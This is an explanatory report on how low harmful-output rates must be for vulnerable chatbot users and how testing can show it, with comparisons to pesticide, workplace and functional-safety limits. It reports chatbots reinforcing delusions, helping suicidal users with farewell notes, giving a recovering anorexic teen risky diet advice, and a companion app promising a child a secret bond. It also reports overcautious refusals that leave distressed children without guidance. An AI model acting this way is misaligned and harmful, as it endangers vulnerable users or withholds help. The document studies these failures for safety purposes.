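# How low harmful-output rates must be for vulnerable users of AI chatbots, and how testing can show it

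## What is a residual failure rate, and what is it a rate of?

The residual failure rate of an AI chatbot is the share of relevant interactions that still end in failure when all of its safeguards are running. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer messages using a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage piece by piece. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and respond with care to people in distress. Many also add safeguards such as classifiers (small models that scan a conversation for signs of danger) and banners that show a helpline number. These measures have made harmful answers rarer but have not eliminated them, and ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

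A failure is an output that breaks the standard set for the user who receives it. Omitting something the standard requires, such as a referral to a crisis line, is also a failure. The standard varies with the user because the harm does. For example, tips for extreme fasting may have little effect on most adults but endanger someone with an eating disorder. A vulnerable user is someone for whom a given failure is more likely to occur or to cause serious harm because of their age, condition or circumstances. A person in crisis is at acute risk during the conversation, for example because they are suicidal or psychotic. The limit is the highest residual failure rate that someone judges acceptable for a stated group and type of failure.

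### Why some failures remain

At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question asked twice can therefore get a refusal and then a harmful answer. Each prompt has what researchers call an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the failure when the model answers it once. If that chance is one in ten thousand, a tester who asks once will almost certainly see nothing wrong.

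Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models without trying to bypass the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, built from the most likely word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random draws per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1.6% to 63.9%, and Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five on single answers, rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These are small models, so their percentages are weak evidence about the large commercial ones, but with any chatbot that samples its answers, repeated draws can produce harmful answers that a single answer doesn't reveal.

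Reducing the randomness of a model's answers does not eliminate failures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, varied the "temperature", the setting that controls how readily a model picks words other than the most likely one. Google's small model Gemma 3N failed on about 5.5% of answers to safety-related prompts at temperature zero and about 7.6% at temperature one. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B failed less often at the higher temperature, with its rate falling from roughly 8% at zero to 3% at 0.8. For some prompts the bad answer is the most likely one, so a low temperature makes the model give it more consistently.

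Scale turns a small rate into a steady count. The expected number of failures is the volume of interactions times the rate, so a model that fails once in a million queries and receives a million a day will produce one failure a day on average. The chance of at least one failure is a different quantity. If each of n independent interactions fails with probability p, all of them succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one fails with probability

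1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a million queries a day and a failure rate of one in a million, the probability of at least one failure in a day is 63%, so about one day in three would pass without a failure. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the two quantities as equal, which is a fair approximation only when n times p is much smaller than one.

### What counts as a failure

Harmful content is the obvious kind of failure, as when the chatbot describes a method of suicide or agrees with a delusion. A missed crisis signal is harder to spot because every sentence of the answer may be harmless. Axios, in *Study* (2026), reported on tests by Transluce, a nonprofit that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide outright, but most would still help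 with a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. An evaluator who counted only harmful content could record steady progress while missing this second kind of failure.

The definition can also change which model looks worse, and by how much. Broadwater collected 9,000 answers from each model, 100 to each of 90 prompts, and gave every answer one label. Counting only harmful content, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%. Adding answers where the model should have refused but didn't raised the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%. Adding gibberish as well left Gemma's rate unchanged and raised GPT-OSS's to 7.8%. On the same outputs, Gemma's failure rate was about four, eleven or two and a half times that of GPT-OSS, depending on the definition.

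Needless refusal is the opposite error and must be counted separately, because a chatbot that refused everything would have a perfect record on harmful content. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of benign requests on topics such as suicide prevention research. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also presents the two errors side by side and reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra improves on its predecessor in both.

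Mixing the two gives odd results. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support, on 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded by risk. Ash answered directly 11% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 54% of the time, and the paper's abstract counts direct answers as "enabling or harmful content". But the questions include how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. On the lowest-risk questions, GPT-5 always answered directly and Ash did so 5% of the time. On the highest-risk questions, both almost never did. Ash may therefore have scored better partly because it was less helpful on low-risk questions.

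### What to divide by

The same paper shows how much a rate can depend on the choice of denominator. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The researchers drew 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025 and used a language model as the grader, the person or model that decides whether something is a failure. Here the grader decided only whether a conversation touched on suicide or self-harm, and it flagged 800. Ash's safety classifier had already caught 456 of those. Psychologists reviewed the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot had offered crisis resources on its own in 77 of the 80, which left three failures, all involving self-harm without suicidal intent.

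| Three failures, divided by | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| all sampled conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| conversations that the grader flagged | 800 | 0.38% |
| confirmed-risk conversations that the classifier missed | 80 | 3.75% |

All three rates are correct. The lowest includes thousands of conversations in which nobody was at risk, so no crisis referral could have been missed. The highest covers only cases where the classifier had already missed the risk, so it measures only the second safeguard, the chatbot itself. For a person who brings up self-harm, the useful figure is the rate per at-risk conversation. It can't be calculated exactly from the audit because the psychologists did not read the 456 conversations that the classifier had flagged. If all of those involved a real risk, the total would be 536 at-risk conversations and the rate about 0.56%. Any at-risk conversation that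 the grader overlooked is missing from both the numerator and the denominator, which is why Stamatis and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. The rate is also based on only three failures, so the true rate could be two or three times higher by chance alone.

The failure rate also depends on the unit counted. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios. The multi-turn test also required more of the model, such as asking clarifying questions and offering resources without being overbearing, so length alone does not explain the gap. Sometimes even a whole conversation is too small a unit. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes users who show signs of harmful intent in one conversation and make a related, innocent-looking request in another.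 A reviewer who reads only the second conversation may pass an answer that would count as a failure given the user's history.

For parents or a regulator, the natural unit may be the user-year, the chance that one person encounters at least one failure in twelve months. In an invented example, a chatbot fails in one conversation out of 10,000 and a teenager has 300 conversations a year. The cumulative formula gives the teenager's chance of encountering at least one failure that year as 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%. Among a million such teenagers, nearly 30,000 would encounter one.

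That calculation assumes everyone runs the same risk. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that 99% of the teenagers never meet a failure and the other 1% meet one in every hundred conversations. The average is still one failure per 10,000 conversations. Fewer than 10,000 of the million teenagers are now affected, but each teenager in the 1% has a 95% chance of at least one failure in the year, and they average three each. If those are the teenagers with an eating disorder or suicidal thoughts, a rate averaged over all users doesn't show how often the system fails the most vulnerable ones.

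### The rate in use and the hard-set score

The rate in use is how often a failure occurs in real traffic. It is an average of elicitation probabilities, with each prompt and the conversation before it weighted by how often users send it. A hard-set score is the share of test cases that the system handles safely when a developer has picked the cases for their difficulty. It doesn't measure how common such cases are in real traffic. Press coverage of ChatGPT in October 2025 treated the two as the same.

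That month OpenAI published its first estimates of how many people talk to ChatGPT while in danger. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, which would make about 1.25 million such messages daily. Both figures are rough. OpenAI says its detectors must tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of such rare conversations, and that small changes in method can change the estimates considerably. The estimates measure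 how many people and messages show signs of risk, not how often ChatGPT failed to respond well.

The same announcement reported that the new version of GPT-5 scored 91% on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) took this to mean that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time. Nothing OpenAI published supports multiplying that 9% by 1.2 million to conclude that 108,000 people a week go without a referral. The company chose test conversations that were highly likely to draw out a bad response, and it stated that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The score also covered several safety conditions, so a response could fail for reasons unrelated to helplines.

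How far the 9% might be from the failure rate in real use depends on what share of real crisis conversations are as hard as the test, which OpenAI did not publish. As a hypothetical example, if the model fails in 9% of hard conversations and 0.1% of the others, its overall failure rate is about 0.14% when one crisis conversation in 200 is hard and about 4.6% when half are. The rate in use will usually be lower than the rate on a hard test set. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly. But a lower rate in use is not guaranteed, because a new model may fail in ways that no earlier one did.

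In its one result from live use, OpenAI estimated that its updates had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standard on self-harm and suicide by 65%. Without the starting rate, readers can't calculate the rate after the updates. A 65% cut could be a fall from 1% to 0.35% or from 0.01% to 0.0035%.

Live and offline results can even move in opposite directions, as they did a few weeks later in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). (A system card is a developer's report of a model's safety tests at release.) On the hard set for mental health, which covers delusions, psychosis and mania, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883, down from its predecessor's 0.944. In early live tests, in which some users received the new model and others the old, it did slightly better than its predecessor, though with low statistical confidence. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the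 hard-set score on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, fell from 0.812 to 0.785, while the live measurement improved with high confidence.

These results need not conflict. The offline conversations are typically very long, and OpenAI seeds them with bad responses from older models, so they test whether the new model can recover when a conversation has already gone badly wrong. The live measurements show how often things go wrong among actual users. A model can improve in common conversations while getting worse in extreme ones, and a conversation with a person in crisis may well be extreme. Bad responses are also so rare that a small live trial leaves wide error bars, and by the time a larger trial has narrowed them, the failures have reached real users.

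A hard-set score also differs from a residual failure rate because the test may leave out parts of the system that users encounter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats that its error rates do not represent average traffic and adds that the company runs its main hard-set tests on the model without system-level safeguards. The tests for users under 18 keep the age protections on, but OpenAI does not offer those scores as estimates of frequency either. Anthropic leaves out the standing instructions that Claude normally receives, and Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash without its classifier. Such tests are good for comparing one model with the next if the test stays the same, but it often changes. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 model scored 0.933 on self-harm intent in that month's system card and 0.893 in November's.

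Anyone who offers a chatbot to children or to people in crisis therefore needs to set a limit on the residual failure rate for each group and each type of failure. They also need to decide what evidence, from a finite number of tests or from live traffic, would show that the rate is below that limit.

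## Who counts as vulnerable, and how much worse is the same answer for them?

Users can be vulnerable because of a fixed trait, a lasting condition or a passing state. Age is a trait, so it applies in every conversation, whatever the subject. An eating disorder or a psychotic illness is a condition, which may last for years, fade and come back. Circumstances such as heavy debt or isolation are similar. An acute crisis is a state that can begin and end within hours. A company can ask for a user's age at sign-up and may learn of a condition from earlier conversations, but it usually has to recognise a crisis from the current conversation alone.

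One person can be vulnerable in all of these ways. A 17-year-old recovering from anorexia is already vulnerable through age and illness, and a bad evening can put her in crisis as well. The crisis can begin partway through a conversation. Sometimes the cause is outside the conversation, such as a message from someone who has just left her, but the chatbot may also contribute. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes a loop in which a chatbot agrees with a user's suspicion, the user becomes surer of it, and the chatbot then agrees with the stronger version. In simulated ten-turn conversations between GPT-4o-mini and users with different levels of paranoia, the two sides strengthened each other's beliefs.

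Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, found a similar drift in 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots. The replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, fastest when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. In both studies a language model played the user, so neither shows how often a real person's state changes. Still, a label given to a user at the start of a conversation can be out of date by the tenth message.

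### Exposure, failure and severity

Being vulnerable can raise a person's risk in three ways. The person may have more conversations on dangerous topics, the chatbot may be more likely to fail in those conversations, and a failure may do more damage. For one user over a year, the expected harm is roughly

n × p × h,

where n is the number of conversations on the dangerous topic, p is the chance that one of them ends in failure, and h is the average harm when it does. Because the three multiply, moderate differences can combine into a very large one. In an invented example, an adult asks about dieting twice a year, with one failure per 1,000 conversations and one unit of harm per failure. A teenager with an eating disorder asks 40 times, meets failures at twice the rate and suffers ten times the harm from each. Her expected harm is 20 × 2 × 10 = 400 times the adult's, although the failure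 rate has only doubled. What limit such a multiple would justify is a separate question.

The evidence on exposure is limited. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that 12% of teenagers turn to AI for emotional support. The figure doesn't show how often teenagers bring up self-harm, or whether adults do so less often.

There is better evidence that chatbots fail vulnerable users more often. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave each simulated user one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or help with a risky plan. A grader model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Users with psychosis or mania received the worst answers, and those with obsessive-compulsive disorder received the least concerning ones. Scores were significantly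 lower when a psychologically healthy adult pursued the same six aims.

The chatbots' scores also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 and GPT-5 averaged 3.02, while xAI's Grok 4 did worst. All nine models date from 2024 and 2025. The simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, so the scores don't estimate how often chatbots fail in actual use.

To isolate severity, researchers have to hold the answer fixed and change only the person who receives it.

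### The same answer for different people

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, did this with advice on health and personal finance. They used 48 questions modelled on Reddit posts and containing no personal details, six for each of eight themes such as dieting, problem drinking and debt. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advising wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 factors, including age, income, health and social network, and high vulnerability meant several problems at once, such as chronic illness combined with isolation. The researchers kept three profiles per level for each theme. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, answered the questions without seeing any profile.

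OpenAI's model o3 graded every answer in two ways. For context-blind grading it was given only the question and the answer, while for context-aware grading it was also given a user's profile and rated how safe the answer was for that person. Each time it rated the likelihood of harm, its severity, and the adequacy of the answer's warnings and referrals. It then gave an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), where 3 means "somewhat unsafe" and 5 means "safe".

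| Advice and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |

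For highly vulnerable users, the mean score fell by 1.8 to 2.2 points in every row, from about 5 to about 3. One profile is a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia and is still in therapy. The question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommended eating less, weighing oneself every week and measuring one's waist, all of which could trigger a relapse for her. It mentioned disordered eating only in its last line.

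The paper's financial example is less convincing. It concerns a small inheritance and a single father who owes $3,500 on credit cards. Kempermann and colleagues object that the answer recommends putting the money in savings, where it would earn less than his debt costs him. But the answer later recommends paying off high-interest debt.

The size of the fall also depends on the grader's instructions. The context-aware prompt allowed o3 to score answers one point lower for highly vulnerable users than the prompt's general rules suggested, and one point higher for users with low vulnerability. This allowance may account for about half of the two-point fall and all of the rise for users with low vulnerability. The medium group gives a cleaner comparison because the prompt made no such allowance for it. In that group, health scores still fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points, while finance scores fell by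 less than 0.3. A user's circumstances seem to change how safe health advice is, but the two-point figure probably overstates the effect.

Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against human experts' judgement, and a model grader can also err by making the fall look too small. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 grader models and found that they were unlikely to change a safety rating when the context departed from their prior assumptions. The three profiles per level and theme are not a representative sample of users. A mean score of 3 is also not a failure rate, which would require deciding which scores count as failures and counting them.

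Real users may mention their circumstances, and the chatbot could then adapt its answer. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They chose the facts either by what professionals considered most relevant to safe advice or by what regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. With five facts, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still roughly a point below the context-blind score. Disclosure helped more in finance than in health. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between the two scores shrank from 1.88 to 0.71 points in finance and from 2.14 to 1.32 in health.

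The method of choosing facts made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because the two lists were so alike, sharing an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health questions. But people may not type what they say they would, and the study covered only single questions, without the memory that some chatbots keep between conversations. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how such memory can also cause harm, because stored personal details can lead a chatbot to treat a harmful request as legitimate.

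Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same seven-point scale to real conversations. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which covered December 2022 to February 2026 and contained 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers once on their own and once with a profile built from what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. Each conversation received the score of its worst answer.

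Without the profile, 21% to 26% of health conversations, depending on the country, scored 3 or lower, which counts as unsafe. Adding the profile raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations that had looked safe turned out to be unsafe for the person asking. Fitness advice went from one of the safest-looking topics to one of the riskiest. This is stronger evidence than invented profiles can give, because the users and their conditions were real. However, the scoring rules come from Kempermann and colleagues, so they may include the same one-point allowance, which is enough to move a conversation from "moderately safe" to unsafe.

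### Tests with simulated children

Researchers have few real conversations between children and chatbots to study, so they mostly write questions in a child's voice or have a language model play the child. It is uncertain how closely either method matches what real children say to chatbots.

*LLM Safety for Children* (Rath, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated children with simulated adults. GPT-4 created 560 child personas with varied personalities and interests, and the process was repeated for adults. Mistral 7B, a model with few restrictions, played each persona for up to five turns and tried to draw out harmful answers, which GPT-4o graded. On sexual content, 75.4% of the children's conversations contained at least one harmful answer, against 16.7% of the adults'. On self-harm, the figures were 55.4% and 28.8%. The six models tested, among them GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Phi-3,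 date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The comparison also doesn't separate differences in what the personas asked from differences in how the models responded, because GPT-4 wrote separate tasks for the children and the adults.

An answer can fail a young child without containing anything harmful. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask and put them to 13 models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They asked each question in three versions, one with no sign that the user was a child, one worded to imply it, and one with an instruction stating the age range. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safe content, suitable language and emotional support. The best model scored 3.31 when there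 was no sign of a child, while every model scored above 3.8 when the age range was stated.

Of the answers to questions about self-harm, 84% were refusals that lacked adequate guidance. A benchmark that treats refusal as safe would count these as successes, though a distressed child would still not know where to get help. Arif and colleagues also examined 65 answers to children whom a parent or relative might be harming. A quarter of the answers told the child to go to a parent or family member without excluding the person who might be causing the harm, and only 31% explicitly suggested an adult outside the situation.

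In five-turn conversations with a simulated child, answers often got worse, mainly because the models resorted to generic refusals and became less supportive. Stating the child's age raised the scores but did not significantly slow the decline.

Herlin reports similar weak spots from KORA, a child-safety benchmark that uses simulated conversations. In spring 2026, KORA tested 32 models from nine providers, including GPT-5.4, and the average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. Models did best on bias and hate, which developers have worked on for years. They scored only 28% on handling mental health and 27% on children's attachment to the chatbot. Telling the model the child's age improved every model's score, by 26 points on average, so many failures seem to occur because the model doesn't know or infer that it is talking to a child. The gain in psychological and emotional safety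 was smaller, at 14 points.

Children are not one group either. Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, simulated four age groups in conversations with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The average safety score was 0.797 out of 1 for ages 9 to 11 and 0.715 for ages 6 to 8, a fall of about 10%. (The paper gives 11.5%, which is the difference divided by the lower score.)

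These four studies tested models rather than finished products, so their percentages don't measure how often harmful answers get past a product's safeguards. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026), trained testers typed prompts into a ChatGPT child account with parental controls on. Unsuitable answers were close to zero in five of seven categories and uncommon in the other two, health and pornography. The account also blocked harmless homework questions, such as ones on anatomy. Other products offer less protection. In KORA's *we evaluated the ai apps kids use*, the companion app Character.AI promised a simulated lonely ten-year-old a secret bond that would never end.

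### How often a bad answer leads to injury

Nobody knows how often a bad answer leads to real injury. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat their scores as measures of risk, not actual harm, and KORA says the causal links between models' answers and real-world harm need more research.

To measure the harm per failure, researchers would need to know which vulnerable users received a bad answer and what happened to them afterwards, then compare them with similar people who received a good answer. AI companies hold the conversations, but the outcomes are mostly in medical records or not recorded. A user who stops writing may have recovered, lost interest or died. Even when a suicide follows a bad answer, the sequence alone doesn't show that the answer caused it.

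Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymised usage data, because outside researchers cannot see what children ask or when they show distress. Such data would improve estimates of exposure and the failure rate, but the harm per failure would remain unknown unless someone also tracked what happened to the users afterwards.

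## How do other fields limit risks to children and vulnerable people?

Regulators of pesticides, chemical plants, machinery and medical devices all limit hazards that affect some people worse than others, often without knowing exactly how much harm those hazards do. Campaigners for safer chatbots cite such precedents. In *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, Reed (2026) argues on behalf of the advocacy group Common Sense Media that children's chatbots need independent testing as much as children's clothes do. He writes that deaths from burning children's clothes fell from one a week to two a year within a decade of US safety officials testing pajamas for fire resistance.

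Other changes may have contributed to that fall, but the test reproduced the hazard itself, because a laboratory can hold a flame to the fabric and see how it burns. Testers can record a chatbot's bad answers, but nobody knows how often such answers lead to an injury. This limits what chatbot developers can borrow from any of these fields.

### The tenfold margin for infants and children

US pesticide law sets a numerical safety margin for children. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set residue limits that give "a reasonable certainty" of no harm to infants and children. The agency must also apply an extra tenfold safety margin to allow for harm before or after birth and for gaps in the data. According to the EPA, a 1993 National Academy of Sciences report had recommended wider use of such margins.

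As Naidenko (2020) explains in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor*, assessors usually start from a dose that did no observed harm to animals. They divide it by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. The child margin divides the result by a further ten. For example, if a hypothetical pesticide did rats no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the usual factors would reduce that to 0.5 milligrams for people, and the child margin would reduce it to 0.05. The extra factor of ten allows for what the studies may have missed, and is not an estimate that children are ten times as sensitive as adults.

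The EPA may replace the tenfold safety factor with a different margin only if reliable data show that the new margin will be safe for infants and children. In *Natural Res. Def. Council v. Epa*, a 2011 case about the insecticide dichlorvos, a US appeals court noted that the Food Quality Protection Act (FQPA) requires the agency to explain why it has not applied the tenfold factor. EPA's *2019 Evaluation of the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids* describes one exception. The agency had used a threefold factor for this family of insecticides in case children's bodies process them differently, but it dropped the extra margin after reviewing new data.

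A strict default can become the exception in practice, as the EPA's tenfold margin for children has. Naidenko reviewed 59 EPA assessments from 2011 to 2019, some of them drafts. For pesticides other than organophosphates, a group of insecticides that includes malathion, the agency had added a child factor in only 5 of 41 assessments of long-term exposure through food. For organophosphates, it had proposed the full tenfold factor in 11 of 12 cases. Naidenko works for the Environmental Working Group, which campaigns on pesticides, but government auditors found something similar: the EPA applied the tenfold factor in 22% of its decisions between 1996 and 2012. These shares don't prove that children went unprotected, because the law lets the EPA replace the margin when it has good data.

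The burden of proof is the useful part for chatbots. Under a similar rule, a developer that wanted to apply the adult limit to children's conversations would need data showing that this was safe, and would have to publish its reasons.

A safety factor of ten does not protect children from chatbot failures in the same way as it protects them from chemicals in food. Many chemicals have a threshold dose below which they do no detectable harm, so a large enough margin can protect every child who eats the food. Dividing a chatbot's failure rate by ten reduces the number of children who encounter a failure, but each failure is as damaging as before.

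### A ceiling and a duty to go below it

Some workplace chemicals have no known safe dose. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive explains how it makes decisions, describes the rules for these chemicals at the time. Employers had to keep exposure under a maximum and then reduce it as far below that maximum as was reasonably practicable. A chatbot's rate of harmful outputs seems to call for the same treatment, because those outputs do damage at any rate above zero.

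HSE applies this reasoning to risk in general. It treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for nearly all workers. For members of the public exposed to a risk for society's wider benefit, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable" for both groups, and HSE usually asks for further reductions only if reasonably practicable measures are available. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

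The test for that comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may stop only when the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so cutting a person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 was worth about £10. Suppose a safety measure cuts risk by that much for each of 200,000 people, preventing an average of two deaths a year. The benefit is £2 million a year, but a company could not reject the measure merely because it cost £2.5 million. HSE sets no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and it does not accept a company's inability to pay as a reason for rejecting a measure.

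HSE calls its numbers guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In construction, for example, the death rate in 1999–2000 was 1 in 21,438, far below the ceiling for workers. In most industries, the duty to keep reducing risk therefore matters more than the ceiling. A chatbot developer that adopted only a ceiling would leave out the more demanding requirement.

HSE also considers whether some people face a much higher risk than average. In the late 1990s, the public's yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took enforcement action because landlords who skipped safety checks were putting their tenants, often young people, at much greater risk. A chatbot with a low failure rate across all users could likewise put some of them at much greater risk.

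HSE assesses risk for "hypothetical persons" whose exposure it specifies in advance, so that it doesn't rely on averages. For a nuclear plant, one might be a child who never leaves the nearest house. Chatbot testers can also construct such people, as Kempermann and colleagues did with their profile of a 17-year-old girl recovering from anorexia. But testers can't calculate the girl's chance of relapse from the wording of a diet plan the way a physicist can calculate how much radiation reaches the child.

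When a hazard's consequences are this uncertain, HSE's procedure is to presume particular consequences and plan for those. Developers could do the same, provided they present the presumed harm as an assumption. The annual ceilings are harder to use, because turning a yearly risk of death into a limit on failures would require a developer to know how often a failure causes a death. If its estimate of that were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the limit would be too.

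### Schools and hospitals near chemical plants

Vulnerable people get explicitly stricter treatment when HSE advises local authorities on new buildings near hazardous sites. It draws contours around each site that show a person's yearly chance of receiving a "dangerous dose". Such a dose would severely distress everyone exposed, send some to hospital and kill about 1%. HSE then sorts proposed buildings by the people who will use them and advises against the more sensitive ones at lower levels of risk. Combining its decision rules with its contours gives these effective limits:

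| Proposed development | Highest yearly chance of a dangerous dose before HSE advises against it |
|---|---|
| 3 to 30 homes at low density | 10 in a million |
| School or nursery on up to 1.4 hectares | 1 in a million |
| Hospital or nursing home on more than 0.25 hectares | 0.3 in a million |

The tenfold step from houses to schools reflects children's fragility, but also how many people are at risk and how hard it would be to evacuate them. An estate of more than 30 homes therefore faces the same limit as a small school. The contours show the risk to a typical house resident, and HSE accounts for vulnerability when it chooses which contour to apply, without changing the risk estimate.

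Chatbot developers could adapt the idea of limiting dangerous doses instead of deaths. They could define a serious failure precisely, such as giving a suicidal user a method, and limit how often it happens without first estimating how many deaths it causes. But HSE has a rough idea of what a dangerous dose does to a hundred people, and developers would lack one for the failure they define. HSE's advice also covers only new developments, and planning authorities can overrule it. It can help keep a future school away from a chemical plant, but many children already use chatbots.

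Regulators sometimes exclude a group altogether. British rules from 1998 banned under-18s from certain jobs in lead smelting and battery manufacture. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) attributes that ban to societal concern, not to a calculation that the risk exceeded a numerical limit.

### Risks people choose and risks others impose

HSE's limit on risk to the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. Consent is a common justification for such gaps. *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* (2012), by the industrial safety consultancy Primatech, argues that limits for the public should be cautious because the risk is involuntary.

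The engineer Chauncey Starr made the distinction between chosen and imposed risks famous in his 1969 paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He compared death rates per hour of exposure with benefits, both for activities that people choose, such as skiing and hunting, and for things that society largely imposes on them, such as electric power. He estimated that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from imposed ones with similar benefits.

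Starr used accident statistics to infer how much risk people accept, so his method counts a risk as accepted when people put up with it, even if they had no idea how large it was. His factor of 1,000 and HSE's factor of ten measure different things, but they are so far apart that neither looks like a constant that other fields could adopt.

The risk from using a chatbot is neither clearly voluntary nor clearly involuntary. It is voluntary in the sense that nobody forces a teenager to open the app. But Starr's voluntary risk-takers judge an activity by their own values and experience, and can give it up if it seems too dangerous. A ten-year-old can't judge the chance of a harmful answer, and adults rarely have the figures to do so either. Someone with psychosis may begin a conversation by choice and become less able to judge it as the chatbot agrees with their delusions. These cases support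 a stricter limit for people who cannot make an informed choice, but they don't show how much stricter it should be.

### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Like an emergency shutdown system in a factory, a chatbot's crisis safeguard must work when a dangerous situation arises. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that perform such safety functions. The International Electrotechnical Commission intends it largely as a basis for standards for particular products and industries (IEC, 2010), so even engineers are not expected to apply it unchanged everywhere.

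The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains that the measure of failure depends on how often the function has to act. For a function that acts no more than once a year, engineers use the average probability of a dangerous failure per demand. For one that acts more often or continuously, they use the frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

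| Level | Failures per demand | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
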